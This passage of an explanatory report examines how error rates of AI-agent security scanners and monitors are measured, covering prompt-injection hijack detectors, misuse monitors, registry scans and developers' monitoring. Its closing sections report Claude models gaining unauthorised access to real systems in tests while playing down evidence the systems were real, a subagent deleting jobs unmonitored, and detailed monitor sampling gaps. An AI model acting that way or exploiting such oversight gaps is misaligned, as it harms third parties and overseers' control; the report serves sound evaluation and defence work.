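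On the full set, about 98% of SkillSpector's flags and 97% of Cisco's are correct, mostly because malicious skills are common there. In a registry where one skill in a thousand is malicious, precision would fall to about 1.8% for SkillSpector and 0.8% for Cisco at the same error rates. SkillFortify catches far more malicious skills but flags nearly half of the sound ones. On the subset, it flags sound skills at about twice the rate of malicious ones, so a flag there is evidence that a skill is sound.

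One source in the subset, SkillFortifyBench, is related to the SkillFortify scanner. The published rates imply that the scanner caught about 87 of the 90 malicious skills from that source and flagged none of the 90 sound ones. On the other two sources, it caught 16.7% of malicious skills and flagged 59.8% of sound ones, so the SkillFortifyBench result alone would have overstated its accuracy.

The malicious and sound skills in the subset also come mostly from different sources. SkillHarm supplies 87% of the malicious skills and no sound ones, while ATR Skill Security supplies 83% of the sound ones. Recall therefore mostly reflects performance on SkillHarm, and the false-positive rate mostly reflects performance on ATR Skill Security.

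Wang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the words in the skills. When the test skills came from the same sources as the training skills, the best classifier caught 96.5% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 9.4% of sound ones. When they kept the subset's three sources out of training and tested on those, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62.4% of sound ones. It had probably learned what sound skills look like in particular collections and treated unfamiliar ones as malicious. It wrongly flagged one sound skill, for the website builder Wix, in the second test after classifying the identical text correctly in the first.

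### Scans that give no verdict

Precision and recall are simple to calculate only if every case gets a verdict. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three model-file scanners on synthetic examples, most of them in Pickle, a Python format that can execute code when loaded. They counted renamed copies of a file as one case, which left 70 malicious cases, 65 benign ones and 10 unlabeled damaged files.

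| Scanner | Malicious: flagged | Malicious: no verdict | Sound: flagged | Sound: cleared | Sound: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 48 | 0 | 45 | 20 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 15 |

ModelScan had perfect precision, recall and F1 on the files it finished scanning, but it finished only 67 of the 135 labelled files (49.6%). Its performance in practice depends on what a team does with the rest. If the team lets them through, ModelScan catches 22 of the 70 malicious files (31%). If the team blocks them, it stops all 70 but also blocks 20 of the 65 sound files.

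Fickling flagged every labelled case on which it gave a verdict, so its perfect recall doesn't show that it can tell malicious files from harmless ones. ModelAudit had a false-positive rate of 92.3%. Both tools warned about harmless files that use custom code to rebuild stored objects. Such code could be dangerous, and a cautious team might want the warning. Lan and colleagues count it as a false alarm because they label each file by whether it is malicious, rather than by whether its format would let it do harm.

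ModelScan gave no verdict on 48 malicious files and 20 sound ones. ModelAudit and Fickling both flagged all 48 malicious files, but ModelAudit also flagged all 20 sound ones, so its flags add no information about which of these files are malicious.

### Hard controls and easy ones

The choice of sound cases can change a result as much as the choice of faults. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. A detector should flag a run if instructions planted in a tool's output have diverted the agent from its task. They reviewed eleven published evaluations, whose mixed test sets contained between 16% and 86% attacks or anomalies. None varied that share.

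Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs. The detector scores a run by the tools the agent called and by simple features such as the number of calls. The area under its ROC curve is 0.879. But if only 2% of runs are attacked, there are 49 sound runs for every attacked one, and an area of 0.879 means that, on average, about six of those 49 score higher than the attacked run.

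With its threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, the detector caught 77.1% of attacks in the test data and flagged 19.2% of sound runs. If 2% of runs were attacked, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 runs, and about 15 of them would be real, a precision of 7.6%.

The figure of 19.2% is an average over two kinds of sound run. About 27% of those in the test were "hard negatives", sound cases that are easy to mistake for faulty ones. The detector flagged 38.7% of these but only 11.8% of ordinary sound runs. If $h$ is the share of hard cases among the sound ones, the false-positive rate is

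$$f = (1-h)\times 0.118 + h\times 0.387$$

| Hard cases among sound runs | False-positive rate | Precision when 2% of runs are attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| All | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Precision thus varies threefold even though the detector, threshold and base rate stay the same. A team whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work will probably get a result nearer the bottom of the table.

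Some test sets include controls that are deliberately hard to distinguish from the harmful runs. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 synthetic agent runs. In one part of the set, every run contains a malicious instruction in a tool's output. The agent obeys it in the harmful runs and ignores it in the controls. A monitor that used the model Gemma 4 to rate the malicious intent in the whole conversation had an ROC area of 0.52, close to chance. When Gemma 4 was prompted to rate the agent's latest action instead, the area rose to 0.985. If the controls had contained no malicious instruction, the first monitor would probably have scored well too, because it could have separated the runs just by detecting the instruction.

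Pramod and colleagues also copied harmful runs up to just before the harmful action, then had the agent refuse. They set thresholds that allowed false alarms on at most 10% of ordinary, sound runs. On most models, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the refusals. A team that wants to know about malicious users might not count these flags as false alarms.

A detector can look perfect when the sound runs in its test are easy to tell from the faulty ones. A plain text classifier that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift had an ROC area of 0.999 and flagged no sound runs. One of its strongest clues was the token "2026", which occurs in 74% of ordinary sound training runs and 5% of attacked ones because a different template produced each category. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of agents exposed to malicious instructions, the same classifier had an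 area of 0.52 and flagged nothing. None of the five detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo runs better than chance. AgentDojo also has a shortcut, since at least one of five fixed attack phrases occurs in 99.6% of its hijacked runs and in none of its sound ones.

One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on both benchmarks. It asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, and needs no training on either benchmark. But with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it flagged 3.8% of sound AgentDojo runs and 31.3% of sound AgentDrift runs. If 2% of runs were attacked, its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. The 3.8% counts calls that the model refused to answer as flags. Excluding those calls lowers the false-positive rate to 2.8%.

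### Thresholds that miss their target

Teams often set a threshold to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examined whether such thresholds hold for activation monitors, which read a model's internal signals. Gao scored a set of sound calibration cases and set the threshold at one of the highest scores. With 100 sound cases and a target of 10%, the fifth-highest score is the lowest threshold that gives 95% confidence of meeting the target.

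That guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same population as the calibration set. On AgentDojo tasks outside that set, two monitors with a target false-alarm rate of 10% raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of sound cases. For the first monitor, the probability of an excess this large by chance is below 0.2%, so the two sets of tasks must have differed in a way that affected the scores.

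Each of Gao's cases consists of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counts as a false alarm for the case. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of safe attempts, as it does with the number of commands in a session, so Gao calibrated on the highest score among the safe attempts in each case.

A good ROC area does not guarantee useful detection at a strict threshold. Another activation monitor had an area of 0.922 when ranking single attempts. At the threshold for a 5% false-alarm target, it raised no false alarms but also detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Thresholds can also be stricter than the target requires. In a test on high-stakes user requests, an activation monitor with a 10% target had a false-alarm rate of 2.0% and detected 65% of the requests it should have flagged.

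Setting a threshold for a 5% false-alarm target requires at least 59 independent sound cases, by the same arithmetic that requires 59 known faults to show 95% sensitivity. A 10% target requires at least 29. Gao had only 23 in a test on web agents, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm, which a careless writer could have reported as a false-alarm rate of zero.

A threshold may stop working when a system gets new tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from their detector and left the threshold unchanged, the false-positive rate (the share of sound runs above the threshold) rose from 19% to 66%. For a second detector, which uses the order of the calls, it rose from 4.5% to 74%. The second detector's training data had included no unknown tools, so its response to them was arbitrary. Replacing about a fifth of the tool names with an "unknown"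 marker during training kept its false-positive rate between 5% and 7%.

### When tied scores rule out a target

Some targets for the false-positive rate are unreachable at any threshold. Suppose a judge rates runs from 1 to 10 and gives 15% of the sound runs a 10. A threshold of 10 then has a false-positive rate of 15%, and any higher threshold flags nothing. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum rate the saturation floor. It was 63% for the Gemma 4 monitor that judged whole conversations, on the runs with malicious instructions in tool outputs. They tested three main Gemma 4 monitors on two kinds of misuse, and in five of the six combinations no threshold could meet a 2% target.

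Gaps between scores can cause the same problem lower on the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message a single whole-number rating. In the test on harmful requests that took several steps, a threshold of 9 produced false alarms on about 14% of sound runs, and a threshold of 10 produced none. A team that would accept false alarms on at most 10% of sound runs would have to use 10, which caught 55% of the harmful runs. The published rates imply 131 sound runs, so the true false alarm rate at a threshold of 10 could still be as high as 2.3%.

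Averaging several ratings makes the scores finer-grained, but it doesn't help if the judge keeps giving the same top score. The Gemma 4 monitor with the 63% floor already averaged five ratings. A team could meet a 2% target by randomly flagging one in 32 of the runs tied at the top, but it would then catch only one in 32 of the harmful runs with that score.

Counting the distinct scores a monitor gives is also an easy way to detect a broken monitor. In one set-up, Qwen3.6 reached its output limit while reasoning, before it gave a score, and the software recorded the lowest score instead. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, and the ROC area fell from 0.967 to 0.500.

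### Using the results in the field

A tool that can't separate obvious planted faults from ordinary controls is unlikely to do better on subtle real ones. Success is harder to interpret because it may depend on how the faults were made or on clues left by the templates. The useful results are the error rates, along with a description of the faults and controls used to measure them.

A team can check the false-positive rate fairly easily on its own traffic, because when faults are rare the rate is close to the share of traffic that the tool flags. The team can then raise the threshold until the number of flags fits its alert budget, without labelling anything.

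Resetting thresholds to reduce false positives may also make detectors miss more attacks. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabelled runs from a kind of work that was not in the detectors' training data. The new thresholds reduced the false-positive rate of the detector that reads tool counts and simple features from between 50% and 72% to an average of between 22% and 31%. But the detector that reads the order of calls then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks when attacks made up 2% of the runs. A team has to plant faults in runs of its own agents, with their usual tools, to find out what its detectors would miss.

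The timing of a flag also matters. Any flag on a harmful run usually counts as a detection, even if it comes before the agent has done anything wrong. With a limit of 10% false alarms, the Gemma 4 monitor that judged whole conversations flagged 96% of harmful multi-step runs. Its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal in at most 17% of runs, and most of the other first flags came too early. A reviewer who opened a run as soon as an early flag appeared might find nothing wrong and dismiss the flag.

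## Scanner findings checked by hand in public registries

A public registry contains real components in their real proportions, unlike a planted test set. ClawHub and Skills.sh list agent skills, and the official registry of the Model Context Protocol lists tool servers. These registries have grown faster than people can review them. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 33,399 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and 65,175 in June, 78% of which had neither a star nor a comment. The registries rely on automated scanners instead and often run several on each item, so different tools can be compared on the same tens of thousands of components. That comparison is easy, but people have to read the components to find out which tools are right.

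### How often scanners agree

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Three were those the registry uses, from Gen, Snyk and Socket. The other two were Cisco's Skill Scanner and an analysis the researchers built on GPT-5.3.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
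| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

The number of suspicious skills therefore depends on how a registry combines the verdicts. If one flag is enough, 8,402 of these skills (31%) count as suspicious. Requiring three flags lowers the share to 2.7%, and requiring all five lowers it to 0.12%. The share also depends on whether skills or repositories are counted. Across 62,219 skills on Skills.sh, 19% had at least one flag, but 46% of the repositories did, because a repository often holds many skills.

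*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) used 67,453 ClawHub skills to compare VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and a static analyser that matches code patterns. The researchers work for NVIDIA and for the foundation behind ClawHub. Together, the scanners flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and 1.3% by all three.

SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static analyser 6.6%. If their flags were independent, about 87% of the flagged skills would have a single flag. The actual share was 81.9%, so the scanners agree slightly more than chance would predict.

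Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of chance-corrected agreement, puts a number on "slightly". It compares the share of cases on which two tools agree, $p_o$, with the share on which they would agree if their flags were unrelated, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the shares of cases that each tool flags. VirusTotal and SkillSpector agreed on 53.3% of skills, with 3,286 flagged by both and 32,658 by neither. If their flags were unrelated, they would agree on 51.1%. Kappa is therefore 0.022 divided by 0.489, or 0.045. The other two pairs of tools had kappas of 0.054 and 0.082.

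A low kappa can also come from unequal flag rates. SkillSpector flags six times as many skills as VirusTotal, so even if it had flagged everything that VirusTotal flagged, their kappa would have been only 0.16. Unequal flag rates don't explain the low kappa between VirusTotal and the static analyser, which flag similar numbers of skills. Their kappa could have reached 0.91, but it was 0.054. They had 586 flagged skills in common, compared with about 343 expected by chance.

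If VirusTotal and SkillSpector were testing for the same thing, one of them would be wrong about each of the 31,509 skills on which they disagree, so at least one scanner would be wrong about 23% or more of all the skills. We can't tell from the counts which one. VirusTotal would have a precision of 63% and a sensitivity of 10% if SkillSpector were always right, and these two figures would be swapped for SkillSpector if VirusTotal were always right.

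### Whether the scanners look for different things

Koc and colleagues reply that the scanners check for different things. VirusTotal checks a skill's files for malware, while SkillSpector examines its instructions and the permissions it requests. SkillSpector gave a score of 100 to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files through the user's existing login, while the registry rated the same skill clean. Both results are defensible if the score describes how much access the user grants.

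The pattern of flags partly supports this. ClawHub's own automated review, ClawScan, rated 25,504 skills suspicious and 206 malicious. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the suspicious skills but only 7% of the malicious ones, whereas VirusTotal flagged 13% of the suspicious skills and 73% of the malicious ones. However, ClawScan takes the scanners' results as input, so some of this division may reflect which scanner it relies on for each verdict.

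Different aims also can't explain why a scanner gives different verdicts on the same skill. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, ran four LLM-based scanners three times on the same skills, with the same settings and the same small open model. In MalWild, a collection of real skills that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, verdicts changed between runs for 57% of skills with SkillSpector, 64% with Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and 16% with Cisco's scanner. SkillSpector's F1 score varied little (standard deviation 0.027) because most of the changes cancelled out, but anyone who looks up a single skill gets the result of a single run. A stronger model might give steadier verdicts.

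If the scanners have different aims, agreement between them is a poor test of any of them, so someone has to check each scanner's flags against the skills themselves.

### What two reviewers found in 276 skills

Xiong and Zhang checked findings by hand from three scanners on ClawHub: an LLM-based one, a static analyser and VirusTotal. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. To make sure the reviewers read exactly the files the scanners had examined, Xiong and Zhang kept only skills whose latest version matched, file by file, a copy in an archive frozen on March 20. That left 276 skills. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of them, and none had flagged the other 154.

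From this pool they drew 180 skills, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, with at least one from every combination of flags that occurred. Two people, with seven and five years of experience, labelled all 180 without seeing the scanners' output and then settled their differences by discussion. They decided that 69 skills raised a definite concern that warranted human review. Weighting each skill by the size of its group extends the results to the pool:

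| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based | 67.40% | 61.06% | 81.28% |
| Static analysis | 74.84% | 21.67% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 50.74% | 25.11% | 84.54% |

Specificity is the share of sound skills that a scanner leaves unflagged, so VirusTotal's false-positive rate is about 15%. The differences in sensitivity between the LLM-based scanner and the others are well outside the margin of error, but most of the differences in precision are not. The 95% interval for precision is 57% to 92% for static analysis and 56% to 78% for the LLM-based scanner.

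These rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills, or 39%, warranted review. Among the skills with no flag, the share was 24%, or about 37 skills. The three scanners combined therefore caught about 65% of the skills that warranted review, compared with 61% for the LLM-based scanner alone. VirusTotal and the static analyser flagged 25 skills that the LLM-based scanner had passed, but only four or five of those warranted review. These extra layers added little in this pool, although Koc and colleagues conclude from the low overlap on ClawHub that registries need several layers of scanning. The sample is small, however, and finding a single piece of real malware could justify many unnecessary reviews.

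None of these rates describes ClawHub as a whole. The pool is a non-random 0.4% of the skills that all three scanners covered. It includes only skills that were in the archive by March 20 and had not changed since. That rule excludes about half of the June registry, which appeared after that date, and every older skill whose author had updated it. Weighting restores the proportions of the pool, but it can't account for the excluded skills. Even if the error rates applied to the whole registry, the precision would not, because it depends on the share of skills that warrant review. A flag from the LLM-based scanner multiplies the odds that a skill warrants review by about 3.3, so in a registry where 5% of skills warranted review, the scanner's precision would be 15% instead of 67%.

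### Precision by type of fault

One person has done a larger check of tool servers. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) took a snapshot of the official registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of 14,353 servers for eight types of fault, using 31 text patterns. The scanner found no cases of one type, hidden instructions in a tool's description. Kraishan drew 42 findings from each of the other seven types and judged all 294 by hand, along with 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing.

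| Type of fault | Confirmed, of 42 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Software dependency without a fixed version | 39 | 0.93 |
| User's credential passed on to another service | 33 | 0.79 |
| Network access without authentication | 30 | 0.71 |
| Outbound requests to unchecked addresses | 30 | 0.71 |
| Passwords or keys handled insecurely | 16 | 0.38 |
| Overly broad permissions | 10 | 0.24 |
| Command injection | 7 | 0.17 |

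The spread arises because the matched text shows more of some faults than of others. A missing version number is itself the fault, so a match is nearly enough to confirm it. Command injection exists only if an outsider can insert their own text into a command that the server runs. Confirming it requires tracing where that text comes from, and a pattern can match the command without doing so. Kraishan suggests letting findings like missing version numbers block a software build, and tracing the data automatically for findings like command injection before a person reviews them.

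The pooled precision is 0.56 (165 of 294), but it gives every type of finding equal weight. In the registry, 1,373 servers were flagged for missing authentication and only 152 for command injection. Weighting each type by the number of servers flagged raises the average to about 0.68.

The headline count needs the same care. The scanner reported at least one high-severity fault on 1,599 servers, or 11.14%. Kraishan multiplied the share of servers for each type by that type's precision:

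| High-severity fault | Servers with a finding | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Network access without authentication | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| User's credential passed on | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Any of these | 11.14% | about 7.6% |

Correcting for the hand checks cuts the headline count by about a third, to roughly 1,090 servers. Command injection, which looked more common than passed-on credentials in the raw figures, turns out to be much rarer. Kraishan still concludes that one in nine servers lacks authentication, but that is the uncorrected share for all high-severity faults. The corrected figure for missing authentication is about one in fifteen.

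This correction removes false alarms but, unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, does not add missed faults. Kraishan found a real fault in 2 of the 120 unflagged files, a miss rate of 1.7%. Kraishan treats this rate as small, but the scanner found nothing in about 244,000 files, and if the 120 were typical, about 4,100 of those contain a fault. By comparison, the scanner produced only 4,719 findings, of which perhaps two thirds were right. The estimate of missed faults rests on only two cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 1,200 files to 14,400. But both cases were passed-on credentials, a high-severity fault, so the true share of vulnerable servers could be well above 7.6%.

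*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) reports a test of a different scanner, SCAN-MCP, on 100 tool servers. Manual validation confirmed 124 of its 150 findings, a precision of 83%. SCAN-MCP produced 1.5 findings per server, over four times as many as in the census, and a larger share of them were correct. This gap also suggests that the census scanner missed many faults, though the two projects may have sampled different servers and counted different things as faults.

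### A systematic false alarm

False alarms often share a cause that can be found by checking findings by hand, but not from totals alone. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) maintain a library of 163 skills for research work, described in *Scientific Agent Skills*, and scan it every week with Cisco's scanner. The August 2026 report lists 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Three rules produced 28 of the critical findings. These rules fire when a skill both contacts the network and reads an environment variable, where programs commonly keep their keys.

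Code that steals a key would read it and send it elsewhere, but almost any skill that uses an online service also has to read its own key and send it to the company that issued it. Kassis and colleagues identified this as a systematic false alarm. They had checked all 33 critical findings from a July scan and upheld none, but had not yet checked those in the August report.

Independent evidence supports the maintainers, who have an obvious interest in clearing their own work. Yang and colleagues classified by hand 2,790 findings that had led scanners to block sound skills. The most common cause, at 36%, was access to credentials or local settings, and nearly half of those findings concerned ordinary interactions with a service. For example, one skill that makes phone calls for its user was blocked for sending its key to the phone-call service that had issued it.

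In this library, most of the skills graded "critical" were logging in. A rule that ignored every skill that reads a key and contacts the network would prevent such false alarms, but it would also miss skills that steal keys. A better rule would check where the key is sent.

Checking by hand also shows why scanners miss malicious skills. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an LLM-based scanner called skill-vetter let malicious skills through 177 times. In 151 of those cases, its report or log showed that it had identified the harmful content and then dismissed it, most often because the skill's own files contained no code to carry out the instruction. The quality gate that Zhang and colleagues studied also failed after detecting the problem.

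### How far to trust the labels

Hand labels are the best ground truth available for a registry, but people revise them. MalWild contains 157 skills labeled malicious, found in a search of 98,380 public skills. Yang and colleagues reviewed these and confirmed 95 as malicious, judged 34 benign, and found that the other 28 were either risky without ill intent or unclear in intent. In a second collection of real skills, they confirmed 148 of 193. A scanner that agreed with these reviewers about every skill would have a sensitivity of only 61% against MalWild's original labels.

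Much of the difference comes from definitions, which also set the base rate. The 95 confirmed skills are about 0.1% of those searched, and ClawScan rated 0.3% of ClawHub's skills malicious. Kraishan's corrected figure for high-severity faults is 7.6% of servers, and Xiong and Zhang's reviewers wanted a person to look at 39% of their pool. These figures are compatible because a skill can deserve a second look without being an attack. Accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without the definition used. VirusTotal's 25% sensitivity is for anything that two careful readers would send for review, including privacy and financial concerns, and its sensitivity to malware could be far higher.

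The same distinction applies to SkillSpector, which recommended against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues checked. If 0.3% of the skills are malicious, only about one in 150 of these recommendations would concern a malicious skill, even if SkillSpector caught every one. The rest might still be sensible warnings about broad powers, but "do not install" is a strong way to word them.

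A different weakness of Kraishan's labels is that nobody else checked them. The written rules count any case the rater couldn't decide as a false alarm. This avoids overstating precision, but it probably affects some types of finding more than others. A rater can easily tell whether a version number is missing, while command injection can be very hard to judge from the code alone. Part of the spread from 0.17 to 0.93 may therefore reflect undecided cases, and a second rater would help show how much.

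Automated verdicts are the weakest substitute for ground truth. A version of GPT-5.5 produced nearly all of ClawScan's verdicts, and Koc and colleagues call them "silver" labels and avoid using them to measure accuracy. VirusTotal's precision would be 65% if scored against ClawScan's verdicts, compared with 51% when scored against those of the two human reviewers. The two figures cover different sets of skills, which may explain part of the gap, but ClawScan also takes VirusTotal's result as input, so its verdicts will tend to agree with VirusTotal's.

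Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to clear flags. They took 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged, and gave a model excerpts from the surrounding code repository. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. Many of the flags were probably false, since a skill that looks odd alone can make sense as part of a larger project. But a case stayed flagged only if the repository itself looked suspicious, so a malicious skill inside an ordinary project would have been cleared. Two researchers then inspected 18 of the repositories and found all of them benign. Because the sample was so small, the true share of malicious repositories could still be as high as 15%.

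Even a correct label applies to only one version. Kraishan found that 51% of tool servers with more than one published version had changed their description, software packages or network address. Half of those made their first change within a day of publication. Of all the multi-version servers, 4% had moved to a different host under the same name, which might be a routine migration or a takeover. Xiong and Zhang avoided this problem by requiring every file to match, but this left them with 276 skills instead of 61,990.

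## What AI developers report from monitoring their own models

The runs of an AI company's own agents stay on its servers, unlike skills in a public registry, which anyone can download and read. Outsiders know about these runs mainly from what the company publishes. The runs come from real traffic, so faults occur in them at their real base rate. But the developer decides which runs to scan, what counts as an incident, how severe each incident is and which figures to release.

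A developer can label the same transcripts differently after further analysis. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, after a longer analysis of the same transcripts, Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned, because they had played down evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

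### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. To find out whether this had happened elsewhere, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from security research, other evaluations, training and subagents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the transcripts it flagged.

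| | Transcripts or runs | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 481 million | 100% |
| Escalated to the second stage | 9.2 million | 1.9% |
| Runs in the four known incidents | 7 | about 1 in 69 million |

The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". The four incidents include seven runs because one of them consisted of four runs against the same target.

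With so few real cases, even a very good second stage would produce mostly false flags. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the transcripts with no real problem, people would have to read about 920 false flags along with the seven true ones. For half the flags to be right, the false-flag rate would have to be about one in 1.3 million. A company can work through 920 false flags once, but it would need a much lower rate to run the same search every day.

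The incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's first search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. Six of the seven runs were among them, or about one in 23,500. That is nearly 3,000 times the rate in the larger search, which included many transcripts with no sign of internet access. Neither rate is much help in estimating how often such incidents occur in ordinary use, because all four happened in tests built by one outside partner.

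Finding the four incidents again is also a small test of the search itself. On its own, it shows with 95% confidence only that the sensitivity is above 47%. The absence of new incidents adds some information. If two more were hidden in the transcripts, and the search caught each of the six independently with the same probability $s$, the chance of catching the four known ones and missing both of the others would be

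$$s^4(1-s)^2$$

This chance is at most 2.2%, whatever the value of $s$. With only one hidden incident, it could be as high as 8.2%, so the result doesn't rule out a single hidden incident. The calculation rests on the doubtful assumption that a hidden incident would be as easy to find as the known ones. If its transcript contained none of the signs the first stage looked for, it would never have reached the second.

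Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage cleared could not settle this, because incidents are too rare. Reviewers would have to read well over 100 million transcripts to show that the first stage had missed fewer than ten incidents. A much smaller sample could test whether the first stage recognised internet access. If the first stage had overlooked access in one of every 1,000 transcripts it cleared, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one such case.

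The count of four also depends on Anthropic's threshold for severity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, describes four kinds of less severe behaviour. In one, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in another it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

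### Runs that nobody scanned

The July search missed the fourth incident because the AI agent Anthropic relied on to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a group that also had internet access. Staff noticed the group in August while assembling files for METR. The incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

A search's overall sensitivity is the share of all incidents that are in the scanned set, multiplied by the scanner's sensitivity within that set. If the set contains three out of four incidents, even a perfect scanner finds only 75% of the total.

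The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic is reassured by monitoring its logs, yet failed to notice about 141,000 runs with unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a search. A monitor of model behaviour might not check for unintended access, which is a fault in a test's configuration. The objection is stronger for the six runs in which a model attacked real systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts.

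Sampling also limits the monitoring of Anthropic's everyday internal use, which the company describes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). One monitor sees only what the model wrote, while the other also sees the prompt. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, lists the share of traffic that each one examines:

| Traffic | Monitor sees | Share examined |
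|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

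The cybersecurity incidents all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%, a rate that can measure common behaviours but will almost always miss a rare, serious one. If the sampling picks whole runs, a bad run has a one in 500 chance of reaching the monitor, and the chance that at least one of the seven would reach it is 1.4%. A behaviour would have to occur in about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. If the sampling picks individual calls instead, a long run is more likely to appear, but the sampled calls may come from a harmless part of it.

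A second stage filters out false positives and sends about 50 runs a week to people for review, a small number for a company whose agents work all day.

Sampling misses some runs entirely. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an employee gave an open-ended task to an agent on a sensitive computing cluster, outside the company's logging and monitoring. One of the agent's subagents deleted a large number of jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring record to confirm this.

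The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another gap, which lasted eleven months. A setting disabled the classifiers meant to block dangerous biology requests for about 50,000 contractors. It also stopped the system from recording flags, so the lack of flags from about 133 million exchanges gave no information about misuse. Anthropic later used a language model to review the transcripts it had kept, and the model flagged 62 that didn't come from deliberate attack tests. According to ai.rud.is, none of the 62 showed evidence of concerning misuse. This is good evidence about those transcripts, but how reassuring it is about the rest depends on the model's sensitivity, which nobody can learn by reading only what it flagged.

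### Audits that gave no warning

Anthropic tests its models for harmful tendencies before releasing them. It reported that, for the models in these incidents, this testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A false negative about a whole model can do more damage than a missed flag on one run, because the developer may relax its other precautions.

The behaviour was not especially rare in the right circumstances. Anthropic later built a test with similar features, a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying the newer models' results to real systems because those models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

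Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. If a share $q$ of audit runs uses such a scenario, and the model misbehaves in 80% of them, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-0.8q)^n$$

If a model misbehaves in one run in every 1,000, an audit of 3,000 runs would have a 91% chance of revealing the problem. But no number of runs will reveal misbehaviour that the audit's scenarios never trigger. When an audit finds no misbehaviour, the rule of three can give an upper limit on its rate, but only for the kinds of scenario in the audit.

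Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. Its December 2026 account of measuring alignment discusses two problems with the fixed tests: results may not carry over to real use, and models may realise they are being tested. A low failure rate in both fixed tests and monitored traffic is more convincing than a low rate in either alone, provided the monitor can recognise failures that the tests left out.

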